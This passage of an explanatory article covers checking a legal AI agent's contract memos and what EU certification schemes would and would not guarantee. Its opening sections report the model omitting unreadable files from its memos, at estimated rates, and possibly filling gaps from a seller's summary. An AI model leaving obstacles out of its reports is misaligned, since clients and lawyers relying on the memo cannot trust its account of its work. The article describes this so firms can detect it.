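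After reading the first memo, the partner can solve the problem with one email asking the seller for the password. If the seller won't send it, the partner can still protect the client, for example by making the purchase conditional on Northgate's written promise to stay. Harvey's Niko Grupen praised GPT-6 Astra for this kind of work in OpenAI's September announcement, saying it surfaces unsupported assumptions and "converts gaps into concrete drafting positions". GPT-6.2 Astra can probably do the same, but only if it reports the gap. The best agent would ask for the password immediately and review the other eleven contracts while it waited.

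The partner can't treat the absence of a warning as proof that the model read everything. Suppose that 30 of every 100 such folders contain a file the model can't read, and that the model fails to mention this as often as in OpenAI's coding tasks. About 7 of those 30 memos would then omit the problem. With the 70 memos from fully readable folders, the firm would receive 77 memos without a warning, and 7 of them, or one in eleven, would come from folders the model hadn't fully read. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, it would be about 3 in 73. These are rough estimates, because the rate in legal work may differ from the rate in coding.

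Checking the memo's citations wouldn't expose the gap, because everything it cites from the other eleven contracts is correct. As with the tax figure typed into a workbook, the page itself looks fine. Asking the model whether it read every file isn't enough either, since ChatGPT once vouched for a court decision that it had invented. These checks would work better:

- Before starting, use ordinary software to find files that have a password, are empty or are scans without readable text.
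- Compare the contracts discussed in the memo with a list of the files in the folder. This catches a contract that the model has skipped, but not one that it has filled in from the seller's summary.
- Ask for a detail from each contract that isn't in the summary, such as the exact wording of the termination clause and its page number. Anyone who tries to confirm Northgate's will find that the file doesn't open.
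- If the product keeps a record of the agent's steps, search it for errors.

The partner can also tell the model to end every memo with a list of any files it couldn't open or could read only in part, and to write "none" if there weren't any. A firm that normally asks for short memos should exempt this list from the length limit.

Before relying on such an instruction, the firm can test it on ten old matters, adding one locked file to each folder. If the model still omitted the locked file from its report 22% of the time, it would have only about an 8% chance of reporting it in all ten trials. Ten correct reports would therefore be good evidence that the instruction helps, but not that it eliminates the problem, because a model that omitted the file 11% of the time would still have about a 31% chance of passing all ten.

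## What an EU certification could mean

Running trials on ten old matters takes time, so a firm might prefer to buy a model that an authority has already checked. In the European Union, "certified" could mean at least five things. GPT-6.2 Astra can't be certified in any of these senses today, though services built on it might be.

| Meaning of "certified" | Who grants it | What they examine | Can GPT-6.2 Astra get it now? |
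|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Nobody | The European Commission can inspect documents and test the model | No certificate exists |
| Conforms to the AI Act as a high-risk system | Usually the system's own maker | Risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy | No, only a complete system with a listed use |
| Data protection certification | An accredited body or a data protection authority | How a company handles personal data | No, but OpenAI could apply for a service |
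| EU cybersecurity certification | An accredited body or a national authority | How well a product resists attack | No, the existing scheme is for products, not online services |
| Approval by a bar or court | No general procedure | Varies | No |

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes models from systems. GPT-6.2 Astra is a model, and ChatGPT Work is a system that OpenAI built by adding an interface and tools. Under the Act, only systems can carry the CE mark, which also appears on products such as toys and kettles.

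### Duties for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, and other companies can build on it. Under the EU AI Act, its developer must document it, give those companies the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. GPT-6.2 Astra almost certainly passes that threshold, so OpenAI must also test it for such risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

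According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The article on fines, which took effect a year later, allows the Commission to fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

None of this involves approval before release. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that Europe has no pre-release check and that the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. The American review that OpenAI's president cited at that launch was voluntary and wasn't clearance either.

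OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and the Commission lists it as a signatory. Developers can use the code to show that they meet their legal duties. Its safety chapter requires them to send a report on each new model's systemic risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but they don't need the office's approval to release the model. The main risks in that chapter are weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, so doing well on them doesn't show that a model can read a lease accurately.

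### When a legal tool is high-risk

The Act puts stricter rules on systems with the uses listed in Annex III. In the text on SpringLex, the entry for justice covers systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case. It also covers systems that do similar work in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

A private law firm's drafting tool doesn't fall under this entry. The firm isn't a judicial authority, and when it writes a brief it acts for its client, even if the judge later adopts its argument. The same model could fall under the entry in other hands:

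- **A judge's research assistant.** A system that finds precedents and suggests how they apply to the case is high-risk.
- **A court's anonymisation tool.** A system that only removes names from judgments isn't high-risk. Recital 61, which the German consultancy DATUREX reproduces, excludes purely ancillary administrative work.
- **An arbitrator's assistant.** A system meant to help an arbitrator apply the law to the evidence is high-risk if the award has legal effects for the parties, as it normally does.

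The classification depends on the purpose that the system's provider states in its instructions, contracts and advertising. OpenAI sells ChatGPT Work for general use. A contractor that turned it into a research tool for judges would take on the legal duties of a high-risk system's provider. It's less clear what happens when an arbitrator types the evidence into an ordinary account. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* describes the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, and the final guidelines could help with such cases.

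A listed use can also be exempt from the stricter rules if the system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. For example, sorting a judge's files by date would probably be exempt, but recommending which side should win would not.

### Credit scores and company forecasts

Annex III also lists systems that evaluate the creditworthiness or set the credit scores of "natural persons" (people, not companies), except systems used to detect financial fraud.

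Ordinary financial modelling is outside this entry because it evaluates companies, not natural persons. That holds even if a bank refuses a company a loan after a workbook shows that the company will run out of cash. But the law treats a self-employed plumber who wants to borrow €20,000 for a van as a natural person. A system that reads the plumber's accounts and rates the chance of repayment would be high-risk, even if its output were an ordinary-looking spreadsheet. The exception for preparatory tasks wouldn't apply, because it excludes systems that profile individuals, and a credit score is a profile of someone's finances.

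The bank would have its own duties. Users of credit-scoring systems must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start, according to a paper from the Council of the EU (2024). Data protection law already restricts such scores. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the practices of SCHUFA, a German credit agency, holding that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

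### New dates, and who does the checking

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and that stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. These include tools for judges and credit scoring. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

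The amendment weakened some rules, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it also expands the AI Office's enforcement role. Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI* points out that the Act's transparency duties still take effect on 2 August 2026. One of these duties requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on text their systems generate, identifying it as AI-generated. The mark would not show whether a memo is correct.

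Even after December 2027, a provider will be able to put the CE mark on a legal research tool for judges without having an outsider test it. For AI systems used in credit and justice, the EU AI Act prescribes "internal control". The provider checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. Independent assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies, mainly assess biometric systems and regulated products.

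Self-assessment still has some value, because a provider that breaks the rules risks a fine. The provider must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions and explain how it measured that accuracy. A buyer could ask OpenAI for the same information before the rules apply.

### Data protection and cybersecurity certificates

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has its own voluntary certificates, which last up to three years. One scheme, Europrivacy, is valid throughout the EU. These certificates cover the processing of personal data, so OpenAI could seek one for how ChatGPT Enterprise stores customers' files, but not for GPT-6.2 Astra itself. Such a certificate would help a law firm choose a supplier, but under the GDPR, certification doesn't reduce a company's own responsibility.

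The EU's first cybersecurity scheme, known as EUCC, has been open to applicants since February 2025. Assessors examine products such as chips, smart cards and software for security weaknesses. Customers reach GPT-6.2 Astra over the internet, so a scheme for cloud services would suit it better. The EU's cybersecurity agency drafted one in 2020, but member states spent years arguing over whether it should require protection from foreign governments' demands for data. An American company would find that protection hard to guarantee.

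A security certificate could give a firm some assurance that outsiders can't easily steal its client's contract, but the assessors wouldn't test whether the model understands the contract.

### What OpenAI offers European customers

OpenAI introduced European data residency in February 2025 for the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. It promised to process requests from eligible API projects in Europe with zero data retention, and to store new ChatGPT workspaces' conversations and files in Europe.

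A promise to store data in Europe doesn't necessarily cover processing. A contract can be stored in Frankfurt and still be sent to a computer on another continent each time the model reads it, so a firm should get separate written answers about where OpenAI stores its files, where the model runs and where any connected apps send data. The CLOUD Act of 2018 also allows US authorities to demand data that American companies hold abroad, including in Europe.

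By default, OpenAI keeps API requests and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse, unless the customer has zero data retention. ChatGPT Enterprise administrators choose how long to keep conversations, and OpenAI removes deleted ones within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them longer.

That exception applied in May 2025, when a US court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order affected people with Plus and Pro accounts, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention. A lawyer who uses a personal subscription for client work could therefore lose protections that their firm has negotiated.

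Some of OpenAI's marketing could be mistaken for certification. In September, OpenAI promised "legal-grade controls" for confidential client work, and its November launch post has a section called "Professional outputs that match industry standards". The controls may be good, but EU law has no "legal-grade" category, and the industry standards are professional conventions, not technical standards an assessor could test against.

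### What European lawyers' bodies advise

Bar associations regulate lawyers, so their guidance covers how to use AI tools rather than which ones to buy. The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE) published a guide to generative AI in October 2025. It tells lawyers to understand a tool's limits, verify its output before relying on it and avoid entering confidential information without proper safeguards. It also discusses when to tell clients about using AI. American lawyers have similar duties.

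Germany's federal bar, the BRAK, said in guidance issued in December 2024 that lawyers must check AI output themselves and take responsibility for it. A German lawyer who reveals a client's secret without authority can commit a crime. Lawyers may use outside technology suppliers, but they must choose them carefully and bind them to secrecy by contract. If the supplier works abroad, the secrets generally need protection comparable to what German law provides. OpenAI's promises about location therefore help a German firm assess whether it meets this requirement, and a data protection certificate could help too.

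### What a certificate would show about one document

If a partner in Munich received a memo from a system with all five kinds of approval, the partner could reasonably believe that the supplier handles client files properly, keeps records of what the system does and has published an accuracy rate. If the memo were wrong, those records could help explain why. But the partner still wouldn't know whether the system had read every contract in the folder.

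A certificate for a shop scale is good evidence about each parcel because the scale weighs every parcel in the same way. A language model writes a new text each time, and its errors depend on the files and the question, so a certificate would be weaker evidence about any one document. If the assessors found that 95% of the system's memos had no serious error, a firm that ordered 200 similar memos a year could expect about ten with a serious error, but the certificate wouldn't identify them.

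The certificate might also be out of date. Notified bodies can issue certificates for Annex III systems that are valid for up to four years, although the Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For example, a firm that relied on a September test of GPT-6 Astra would have underestimated how often its November successor leaves obstacles out of its reports.

European certification also wouldn't add German law to Astra for Law's US index. If the memo were about a German lease, the partner would still have to look up each provision it cites, in the version that applied when the parties signed.
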